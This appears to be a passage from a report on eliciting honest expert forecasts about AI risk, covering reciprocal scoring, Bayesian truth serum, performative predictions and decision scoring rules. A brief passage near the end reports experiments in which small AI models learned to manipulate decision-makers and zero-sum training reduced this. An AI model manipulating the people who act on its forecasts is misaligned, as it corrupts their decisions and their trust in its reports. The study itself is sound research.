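Some questions that look impossible to score can still be scored against actual outcomes. A proper scoring rule stays proper if the planner scores only a few questions, chosen at random after everyone has answered. Suppose a company wants to know how ten safeguards would hold up against professional hackers but can afford to test only one. If it chooses that one at random and offers $1,000 for a perfect forecast on it, the expected *m* for each of the ten answers is $100.

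When no outcome will be available, a planner can score people's answers against each other. The simplest method pays two people if their answers match, which rewards the obvious answer over the informed one. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will write "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a version that replaces the random partner with a group of proven forecasters. It works like this:

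1. The organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Members research the question, discuss it within their team and each submit a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer she came to the other team's median.

Suppose the payment is $100 × (1 − the squared gap), and the engineer believes an event has a 30% chance. If she thinks the other team is as careful and well informed as she is, 30% is also her best guess of their median. Reporting 50% would cost her about $4.

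Now suppose she finds a test result that raises her belief to 50%. If there is only a 10% chance that the other team knows about it, she expects their median to be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%. The payment therefore gives her a reason to report 32%, which leaves out almost all of what she learned from the test.

To address this, Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the result, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The engineer can then safely report almost 50%. This works for their example, an obscure article, but not for an unpublished test inside an AI company, because outsiders can't find it however many of them there are.

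Forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The prize is the same in each case, so nobody gains by being the only one to do the work.

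The problem disappears if everyone knows that Anna always does the modelling and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. A well-chosen panel can easily meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet in AI forecasting, because careful people who have studied the same arguments still disagree by large factors about the chance of catastrophe.

Forecasters might also collude, or try to mirror a bias they expect in the other team. To prevent collusion, organisers can hide who is on which team or score people against several teams. Expected bias is harder to deal with. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the method works only if each team assumes the other cares purely about getting the answer right. They also warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

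### How well it has worked

In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. One group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the outcomes, another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery with the same prizes.

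Karger and colleagues rescaled the errors so that the lottery group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, full distributions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
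| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The group scored against superforecasters and the group scored against outcomes did about equally well on central estimates, and both beat the lottery group. When participants gave a full distribution, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the one scored against outcomes (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that people try harder when they expect to be compared with good forecasters. The size of the benefit is less certain because the researchers asked the lottery group to answer as if chatting with friends, which may explain some of the gap. The superforecasters' prizes depended on real outcomes, so the study doesn't show what happens when two teams are scored only against each other.

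As in the inflation experiment, participants had no stake in the answers, so the study does not show whether the method works when people have a motive to mislead.

The second study did use two teams, each with only the other team's forecasts as a target. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen forecasters with strong records estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies' effects for 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

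Despite their agreement, the forecasters greatly underestimated the death toll. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and they typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The United States had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of that September. Nobody can check the policy estimates in the same way, but teams that were so wrong about the total could also have made the same mistake as one another about the policies.

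Karger and colleagues then asked the forecasters anonymously whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 respondents, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at about 15%. Seven respondents said they had used their own team's median to guess the other team's, even if it might be wrong, and four had allowed for bias on the other team. These were skilled people with no obvious stake, so a planner should expect some misreporting in any panel.

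More recent studies have mostly tested whether peer-based scores can identify good forecasters. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asked people for their own forecasts and then for predictions of what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. Those who predicted other people's forecasts well also tended to forecast accurately. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that, in a study of 894 people, peer-based scores measured skill more efficiently than outcome-based scores.

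Scoring forecasters against the crowd's average can rank them more accurately than scoring them against a single outcome, because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 40%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. If the crowd's average is 68%, scoring both forecasters against it ranks them correctly every time.

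Peer-based scores could therefore help a planner choose a panel before any AI questions resolve. But someone who predicts her colleagues' forecasts well in a study with no stakes may still distort her own forecast when her employer's launch depends on it.

### The 2022 extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Hadshar and the institute explain that on questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on their predictions of these two groups' answers.

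Separating the two answers removes the pressure to conform. A participant who thinks extinction is likely can say so and still earn a high score by correctly predicting that others will disagree. But the score also doesn't reward her for reporting her own belief honestly. She could report 60% to alarm policymakers while believing 20%, and her prediction of the other participants' answers would earn the same score.

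*The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the tournament's results, says experts may have been unconsciously protecting their reputations. It lists reciprocal scoring among the tournament's attempts to control for such motives. Reciprocal scoring gave people a reason to study the arguments on both sides, but it could not have removed a reputational motive from their own forecasts.

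People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to be less worried about AI. These are the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or nearly so, by 2100:

| Group | Everyone | Top fifth by reciprocal score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

The evidence that the lower numbers are more accurate is thin. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They were no better at predicting the experts' forecasts, and Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute note that superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential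 risk.

The score may also favour people with typical views, because many people assume that others think roughly as they do. If two equally thoughtful experts make that assumption, the one whose own estimate is 0.5% will come very close to the superforecasters' median by luck, while the one whose estimate is 10% will miss it by a wide margin.

### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalizes an expert who knows she is in the minority, unless the organizer asks for her own view separately. In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, a method intended to let experts with minority views score well.

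1. Each expert picks an answer from a short list.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the panel will pick each answer.
3. The organiser scores the expert's chosen answer by the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by the average predicted share (a geometric mean). The score is positive if the answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted.
4. The organiser adds a second score for how accurately the expert predicted the shares.

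The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. If they do, people who hold an opinion should expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts.

Suppose a survey asks a panel of experts whether AI will be able to do all of a scientist's work by 2050. Before considering their own answers, the experts all think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of the panel will say yes. An engineer on the panel believes the answer is yes. An expert is four times as likely to believe this if the share is 40% than if it is 10%, so she now thinks there is an 80% chance that the share is 40%. By the same reasoning, an expert who believes the answer is no thinks there is a 40% chance that the share is 40%. The engineer therefore predicts that 34% of the panel will say yes, while the other expert predicts 22%.

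If the true share is 40%, the average prediction is 26.2%, and everyone who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.262) = 0.42. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Answer | Score if 40% say yes | Score if 10% say yes | Expected by someone who believes yes | Expected by someone who believes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

The engineer does better by saying yes, even when expecting to be in the minority, while someone who believes the answer is no does better by saying no.

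The example works because everyone starts with the same view of the panel, people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about the panel, and all the others answer honestly. The original method also needs a large panel and a short list of answers, so a planner who wants probabilities would have to group them into bands.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* cites data in which people's starting views differ widely. It also criticizes a 2019 study that used the method for long-range energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, would have earned a high score, but those who predicted a rise of 26–50% would have earned a negative one. No sensible measure of accuracy would rank the middle answer below both of its neighbours, so at least one of the method's assumptions had probably failed.

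Most truth serum experiments have not explained the scoring to participants. The researchers told them only that honest answers would earn the most, which the review calls the "intimidation method". Some of these experiments are still useful here because they gave participants a reason to lie. In one, by Weaver and Prelec, people earned a little for each name they claimed to recognise, including names the researchers had invented. Telling them that honesty would pay removed almost all of the false claims that this payment had added. Another study paid people more for reporting heads on a coin flip, and a similar message reduced the bias toward heads.

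The method worked less well in an experiment on donations to a public good. About 40% of students voted to donate when the vote was real, and 81% did when it was hypothetical. The message about honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it seemed to work only on women and inexperienced participants. AI experts who have seen many surveys may be equally unresponsive to it.

A planner who tells experts that honesty earns the most may also be making a false promise, because this is true only if the scoring method's assumptions hold and everyone else is honest. An expert who checks and finds otherwise has good reason to distrust the next survey.

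### Choice matching

Choice matching uses a question that will resolve to reward honesty on one that won't.

1. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question that nobody can settle soon, such as whether AI will do most scientific research by 2100.
2. Each expert also gives a probability for a related event that will resolve soon, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular research test by 2030.
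3. The organiser groups together everyone who gave the same answer to the long-range question.
4. When the test question resolves, each expert's payment depends partly on her own score and partly on the average score of the others in her group.

Suppose the engineer gives the test a 60% chance. She expects people who answer yes to the long-range question to say 60% too, and people who answer no to say 20%. She therefore expects the first group to get a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the second group's 0.40. If she believes yes, she expects to earn more by saying so, because her payment then depends on people who share her view of the test.

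If she expected both groups to say 40%, she would have no reason to prefer either answer. The method therefore needs a short-range question that divides experts in the same way as the long-range one, and such questions are hard to find. In a Warsaw study, researchers paired willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of people thought the two went together, and 25% thought they went in opposite directions. For AI, two experts who disagree completely about 2100 may give nearly the same forecast for 2030.

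*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend them for science, policy or business.

### When the other forecasters share the stake

The theory behind these methods usually assumes that respondents care about their payment but not about how their answers will be used. Planners worry most about experts who do care how their answers are used. A small extension of Karger and colleagues' model, in which forecasters value both the truth and closeness to their peers, shows how reciprocal scoring can affect these experts' answers.

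Take an expert who believes *x* and reports *r*, while her peers report *P* on average. She dislikes reporting something she doesn't believe, which costs her *a*(*r* − *x*)². Here *a* is the hidden *m* from the earlier model. She loses *c*(*r* − *P*)² in payment for being far from her peers, and she gains *b* times her report from its effect on a decision. Altogether she wants to maximise

*br* − *a*(*r* − *x*)² − *c*(*r* − *P*)²,

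and she does best by reporting

*r* = (*ax* + *cP* + *b*/2)/(*a* + *c*).

Suppose first that her peers have no stake and that she expects them to report *x*. Her best report is then

*r* = *x* + *b*/(2(*a* + *c*)).

With *a* = 50, *c* = 150 and *b* = 20, the payment for closeness reduces the shift in her report from 20 points to five.

Now suppose that all her peers have the same stake and everybody knows it. She expects each of them to shift by five points, so she can shift by 8.75 points without straying far from the group. They can work this out too, and if they all shift by 8.75, her best shift rises to about 11.6. The process stops only when everyone reports the same number. At that point *P* = *r*, nobody loses anything for being far from the group, and

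*r* = *x* + *b*/(2*a*).

The shift is now 20 points, the same as with no payment for closeness. Because *c* has dropped out, paying more for closeness doesn't reduce it. Real experts may not follow the reasoning all the way, so their shift would probably be between 5 and 20 points.

The result is more misleading when only half the experts on the panel have the stake. In the table, all the experts share the same belief, and each knows how many of the others have the stake.

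| Panel and scoring | Shift by experts with the stake | Shift by experts without it | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have the stake, no payment for closeness | 20 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Half have the stake, scored against the whole panel | 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| Everyone has the stake, scored against the whole panel | 20 points | None on the panel | 20 points |
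| Half have the stake, scored against outsiders without it | 5 points | 0 | 2.5 points |

In the second row, the payment leaves the average as wrong as before, but it moves the experts without a stake towards those with one. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 20 points to five, so a reviewer who compared them would see much less sign of a problem.

A planner should therefore score experts against people who don't share their stake, though this penalizes inside knowledge. If an insider with no stake believes 50% and expects the outsiders to say 30%, she does best by reporting 35%. Giving the outsiders the insiders' evidence first would narrow that gap, if the insiders disclose all of it.

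These formulas apply only when the payment depends on the closeness of the expert's own report. In the extinction tournament, participants were scored on their predictions of others, so the payment did not limit how far they could shift their own forecasts. Other designs may resist a shared stake better, such as peer betting, in which respondents bet on how many others will give a particular answer. Its developers show in theory that larger rewards make people more truthful even when they have a reason to lie. Their early experiments are encouraging, though participants found the method harder to understand.

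In Weaver and Prelec's experiment, the message about honesty worked even though all the participants had the same reason to lie. They may have believed that the researchers could detect lies, but an AI expert asked for a probability knows that nobody can tell whether the answer is honest.

### When a panel's later vote becomes the outcome

LEAP also tried scoring a vague question by letting its panel settle the answer later. It asked experts what share of the panel would choose each of three progress scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues at first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

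Critics pointed out that a share of future votes is not a probability. Consider an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks that the panel will fail to recognise rapid progress 10% of the time, and will wrongly say "rapid" 20% of the time when progress is slower. Her probability that the panel says "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

If she puts both error rates at 10%, the answer is 28%. Neither is the 23% she believes.

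LEAP asked about the share of votes, which changes the best answer again. One critic imagined a panel of 57 in which 49 people would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13 would choose it otherwise. Under LEAP's squared-error scoring, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer with her mean, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. (The critic's figure of 35% is slightly off.) If LEAP scored by absolute error, she should answer 13 people, or 23%, which matches her belief only by coincidence.

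Inferring the experts' beliefs from their answers is just as uncertain. If they expected 90% of the panel to say "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% to say so otherwise, an average answer of 23% would imply a belief of only about 4%. But some respondents probably answered the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. Nobody can now tell how many others did, so the 23% is hard to interpret even when it is labelled correctly.

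The institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question with no agreed answer to score against. They also argued that the panel as a whole is more trustworthy than any one member. Even a member who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can provide useful information when asked to predict what colleagues will say, and the researchers can reward that prediction for accuracy.

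That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer still doesn't measure Bob's own view. Someone who says 50% may expect an even chance of rapid progress and a reliable panel, or may expect half the panel to say "rapid" whatever happens. The institute accepted the point about wording and corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also said, fairly, that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence.

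Neither side's argument addresses the possibility that many 2030 voters may be judging their own forecasts. On a panel of 339, one vote moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the prize money gives nobody much reason to vote dishonestly. Reputation could matter more. A researcher who has spent five years predicting rapid progress will probably be quicker to see it, and so will others who made the same prediction. If 20% of the panel would choose "rapid" whatever happened, the share voting "rapid" could not fall below 20%.

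The panel may also change before the vote. If experts who expected slow progress lose interest and leave, the share who say "rapid" will rise even if nobody changes their mind. A planner can avoid both problems by appointing judges who made no forecasts, and by setting the rules for choosing them before the forecasting starts.

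## Handling forecasts that change the decision or the outcome

Scoring rules reward honesty only when a forecast doesn't affect the event it is about. Many AI risk forecasts are performative, meaning that they change the probability of the event, since a company that hears of a serious danger will usually try to reduce it. An expert can improve her score on a performative forecast by making the event easier to predict, even if that means reporting a probability she doesn't believe.

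### When publishing a risk lowers it

Suppose an AI developer will publish an expert's estimate *r* of the chance that criminals use its model in a serious attack this year. The higher her figure, the more safeguards the developer adds, so the true risk becomes

*q* = 0.6 − 0.5*r*.

If she reports 0%, nobody acts and the risk is 60%. If she reports 60%, the safeguards cut the risk to 30% and her forecast is wrong. A self-consistent forecast is still right after everyone has reacted to it. If she reports *r*, the risk becomes 0.6 − 0.5*r*, which equals *r* when *r* = 40%.

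Her expected Brier score is the squared gap between her report and the true risk, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcome is:

(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) = (1.5*r* − 0.6)² + (0.6 − 0.5*r*)(0.4 + 0.5*r*) = 2*r*² − 1.7*r* + 0.6.

The slope of this curve, 4*r* − 1.7, is zero at *r* = 42.5%, where the true risk is 38.75%. Unlike in the earlier examples, she can now affect the second term. Slightly overstating the risk brings in more safeguards, which moves the true risk further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict.

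If a perfect forecast earns $100, exaggerating earns her only about 12 cents more in this case. But the published figure is still 3.75 points too high, and the error is larger in other cases. Under the Brier score, the gap between her best report and the true risk is the report's distance from 50% multiplied by how much the true risk changes for each point she adds to her report. Here that is 7.5 points times a half, or 3.75 points.

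The same incentive can make her understate a danger. Suppose the true risk is 0.9 − 0.5*r*, so the self-consistent forecast is 60%. She gets her best expected score by reporting 57.5%, which raises the true risk to 61.25%. An expert who cared only about her score would leave people in slightly more danger, because a more likely attack is easier to predict.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied two ways a forecast can influence the outcome. In one, the true probability moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of rapid progress attracts investment that speeds progress up. In the other, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who is forecast to win easily don't bother to vote. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, experts gain by misreporting unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

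Suppose a milestone has a 70% chance of being met, and a forecast moves that probability a quarter of the way towards the reported value. Under the Brier score, the expert does best by reporting 80%, which raises the true probability to 72.5%. Chan also considers audits that are more likely to catch larger lies. Such audits reduce the distortion but never remove it, because a very small lie brings some gain with almost no chance of a fine.

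Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone, so that the expert has nothing to gain from influencing the event. A planner could have a reviewer compare experts' answers with their working notes. But Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one, and an auditor who knew the right probability wouldn't need the expert.

### How close a scoring rule can get to honesty

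*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) covers a much wider range of ways forecasts might affect events. For yes-or-no questions, it proves that if a planner knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the probability, some scoring rule will keep the best report as close to self-consistent as the planner likes.

Any rule that achieves this has to penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%, which no study would do.

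Even that option is unavailable when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as "no incident", "minor incident" and "major incident". Some error is then unavoidable under any proper scoring rule, and when the forecast has little influence, the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. In simulations of simple invented worlds, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5–10% under the Brier score. Nobody knows how closely those worlds resemble real AI policy, where a published estimate may change very little.

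More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. In one of their examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run after readers had reacted. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose 10%, which would make a run less likely.

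A large panel reduces the problem more easily than an unusual scoring rule. If the developer in the first example publishes the average forecast of ten experts who share the same beliefs, each expert has a tenth of the influence, and each one's best report falls from 42.5% to about 40.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

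They also analyse procedures that hold the world's response fixed while the expert chooses a forecast. A planner could imitate this by showing a panel a draft figure and asking what the risk would be if the developer published it. In the first example, the panel would answer 30% to a draft of 60%, then 45% to a draft of 30%, and later rounds would settle at 40%. This works only if the experts answer each round separately and don't try to steer the next draft.

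Another remedy is to remove the unpredictability term from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to estimate that term from repeated outcomes and subtract it. The resulting score is an estimate of (*r* − *q*)², which is lowest on average when the forecast is self-consistent. The method needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it might suit forecasts of how often users get past a safeguard, but not forecasts of a single catastrophe.

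### Asking about each action separately

Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which no forecast can be right. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. The actual chance of a wave is therefore 0% after any forecast above 50% and 100% after any other forecast.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability for each action, here 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both are correct whatever the officials decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

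A conditional forecast of this kind works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed actions. In the developer's case, the planner could ask the expert to estimate the risk with the present safeguards and with a specified stronger set. But only one of these estimates will be checked against an outcome, which gives the expert a new way to mislead.

### Misreporting the option nobody will try

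Suppose an expert puts the chance of a serious misuse incident within a year at 80% if the developer releases a model now, and at 40% if it delays for six months to add safeguards. The developer picks the option with the lower forecast, then pays her $100 × (1 − Brier score) for her forecast of that option.

| Forecast for delay | Forecast for release | Developer's choice | Expected Brier score | Expected pay |
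|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 80% (honest) | Delay | 0.24 | $76 |
| 90% (false) | 80% (honest) | Release | 0.16 | $84 |

She earns $8 more by lying about the delay, and the lie doubles the chance of an incident. Her record will look fine because her forecast for the release was honest and nobody will see what would have happened after a delay.

According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always picks the option that looks best in one expert's forecasts, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee the right choice.

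When both risks are below 50%, the safer option is also the more predictable one, so an expert paid for accuracy does better if the developer chooses it. She may therefore exaggerate the danger of release if the developer would accept some added risk for its benefits. Suppose the developer will release the model unless that adds more than ten percentage points to the risk, and the expert believes the risk is 15% with release and 10% with delay. Honest answers lead to release and an expected Brier score of about 0.13. If she says 25% for release, the developer delays and her expected score improves to 0.09.

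Decision markets have a similar weakness. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the decision-maker acts on the final forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 33%.

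Suppose a company uses a market's forecasts to choose between solar and wind, and an expert knows that the solar forecast is too high. If she corrects only that forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because the market pays only for improving the forecast of the chosen option. She earns more by also claiming that wind has no chance of success. The company then chooses solar, and the market pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

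### Three remedies and what they cost

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore honesty by choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker divides the expert's score by the probability of choosing the option that was chosen. The expert then earns, on average, the same as if the decision-maker had tried every option and scored them all, so she gains nothing by steering the choice. Reporting the false 90% in the table would cost her $25 on average.

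Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded carry more weight.

The developer can make the worse option very unlikely, but must then pay much more if that option comes up. With a 1% chance, a perfect forecast would earn $10,000 instead of $100. The developer would also have to go through with a release it considered too dangerous, which few boards or regulators would accept. The incentive disappears if the expert expects the developer to back out.

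Paying the expert a share of the result lets the developer avoid choosing at random. Suppose the developer offers her certificates that each pay $1 if no incident occurs, at every price from 1 to 99 cents, and promises to follow her recommendation. She expects a certificate to be worth 60 cents after a delay and 20 cents after a release. She recommends the delay and buys the certificates priced below 60 cents, which reveals that she estimates a 40% chance of an incident after a delay.

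Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that schemes of this kind can strictly reward honesty about the recommended option's expected value, but not about other details, such as how likely each type of incident is. Rewarding accuracy about those details would tempt the expert to recommend whichever option was easiest to predict. If there are several experts, none can be allowed to bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an option likely to fail.

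When these incentives are applied to AI, the difficulty is deciding what a good result is worth. A certificate that pays only for avoiding incidents gives no reward for the benefits of release. The value of company shares reflects those benefits if they raise profits, but it leaves out much of the harm to outsiders. An employee with shares may therefore honestly recommend a decision that is best for shareholders but bad for the public.

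Hudson proposes scoring experts against one another. Each expert earns her accuracy score minus the others' average, so the experts' earnings always sum to zero. Unlike reciprocal scoring, this method uses the real outcome.

Suppose two experts both believe the example's probabilities, 40% for the delay and 80% for the release, and the developer uses the lower of their two forecasts for each option. If one expert falsely says 90% for the delay, the developer still uses her colleague's 40% and delays, and she expects to lose $25 to her colleague. If she instead says 5% for the release, the developer releases the model and she expects to lose about $56. Steering the developer towards a more predictable option no longer earns her more, because it improves her colleague's score just as much.

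Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat experts and outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can give the guarantee. The main proofs assume that all the experts have the same information, which is reasonable for two copies of one AI model but not for an engineer and an outside critic. The experiments used small AI models in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Zero-sum training kept those models from becoming manipulative and reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Zero-sum scoring would probably discourage human experts from sharing evidence, as other contests do.

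### When the expert wants a particular decision

These remedies deal with incentives that the payment scheme creates, but they don't remove an outside stake, such as a bonus that depends on the launch. Two experts with the same bonus could both call the delay dangerous, and zero-sum scoring would have little effect if the bonus were large enough.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating the expert for what she loses when the decision goes against her. If a launch would earn the engineer $5,000, the company could promise her $5,000 if it delays the launch, on top of an ordinary accuracy payment. This fully removes her incentive to misreport only if the company knows exactly what she stands to lose. Boutilier shows that if the company's estimate is slightly wrong, her incentive to misreport is limited, but few companies could put a dollar value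 on her standing with colleagues or her pride in the product.

Another approach is to raise the approval threshold to offset the expert's exaggeration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an expert who is paid for accuracy and also gains if her report leads to approval. Suppose a developer should release a model only if its safeguards have at least a 70% chance of holding. The expert gains $4 from approval, and a perfect forecast earns $100. Exaggerating by 20 points costs her $4, so the developer sets the threshold at 90%. An expert who believes 70% is just willing to report 90%, while one who believes 65% would lose $6.25 in accuracy pay to gain $4, so she reports a number below the threshold. The developer therefore makes the same decisions as it would with honest reports and a 70% threshold.

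The reported probabilities no longer match her beliefs, so nobody should reuse them elsewhere. The method also fails if approval is worth more than $9 to her, because she would then report 100% even with a belief below 70%. With ordinary survey payments, almost any real stake in a launch exceeds that threshold.

### What an AI study can use

A planner can ask for conditional forecasts in almost any study, even one that doesn't pay for accuracy. The actions they are conditional on need to be specific, because a vague action lets the forecast affect the outcome again. For example, "release" could mean a trial with 100 companies or publishing the model for anyone to download, and a low forecast of harm might encourage the riskier version.

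The wording should also make clear that the action doesn't depend on how safe the model turns out to be. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound, with a 5% chance of an incident, or flawed, with a 45% chance. If the company catches and holds back 80% of flawed models, the models it releases have about a 12% chance of an incident. If it released every model, the chance would be 25%. An expert who hears "if the company releases this model" could reasonably give either answer. The wording "Suppose the company releases this model today, whatever further tests show" makes clear that the expert should give the 25%.

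Eliciting forecasts before anyone fixes the decision rule has much the same effect as hiding the threshold from the experts. But it lets the company choose a threshold that produces the decision it already wanted. People who haven't seen the forecasts should therefore set the rule and give it to an outside party before the forecasts arrive.

Separating forecasters from decision-makers also helps. An engineer who forecasts the risk, recommends the launch and then runs it has an incentive to keep her forecast consistent with her recommendation and her work on the launch. If she only supplies a forecast, and a separate committee weighs it with test results and other panels' estimates, she has less influence on the decision. The committee should record how it used each forecast, so that experts don't misjudge their influence when they answer the next survey.

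If the planner wants to pay for accuracy, the safest questions are those whose answers don't depend on the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) suggests scoring experts on a proxy, an observable quantity related to how well each option would turn out. For example, a developer could commission an outside team to attack the model in a test environment, once with the current safeguards and once with the stronger ones. The experts would forecast both results beforehand, and the developer would run both tests whatever it decided about release.

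Wang and Pfeiffer tested the idea in a simulation, where it led to decisions nearly as good as someone with all the experts' information would make. An AI test would be a weaker guide, since a safeguard can survive a two-week attack and fail after six months of public use. The experts also mustn't be able to influence the test.

Deciding at random whether to release a system is rarely acceptable, but a developer can choose at random among options that are all safe enough. It could draw lots to decide which of two adequate safeguards to introduce first, or which group of customers gets a new feature early. Zero-sum scoring can also reward honest forecasts about several options while the developer randomises only among those it would accept.

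### Warnings that were wrong and warnings that people heeded

Suppose an expert warns of a 60% risk of an attack, the developer adds safeguards, and no attack happens. Critics may call her alarmist, and she may say that her warning prevented the attack, but the absence of an attack is poor evidence for either claim.

Suppose one expert had put the chance of an incident that year at 60% without the safeguards and 10% with them, while a colleague had said 10% and 2%. A reader who initially trusts both equally can compare how well each set of forecasts fits a year without an incident.

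| What the developer did | Chance of a quiet year if she is right | Chance if her colleague is right | Reader's updated chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the safeguards | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Did nothing | 40% | 90% | 31% |

If a company acts on an expert's warning and nothing happens within a year, that barely changes the reader's view of her forecast. If the company ignores the warning and nothing happens, that counts against her forecast much more, though it doesn't prove her wrong.

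A planner should therefore keep both conditional forecasts, their dates, and a record of what the company did. When the year ends, the planner should score only the forecast for the action the company took. Counting the 60% as a miss would penalize the expert for a useful forecast and discourage others from giving them.

Other evidence can help settle the argument. Logs may show that the new safeguards stopped several serious attempts, or that nobody tried. Similar companies that took no precautions may have been attacked. All of this evidence is imperfect, since attackers may avoid a well-defended target and leave nothing in its logs.

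An expert can also easily excuse a bad forecast by saying that people acted on her warning. Experts should state in advance which actions would lower the risk, by how much, and what signs they would expect to see if the danger were real. If an expert predicted that safeguards would block dozens of attacks and the logs contain none, the safeguards are a much weaker excuse for her forecast.

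## Testing whether answers were strategic

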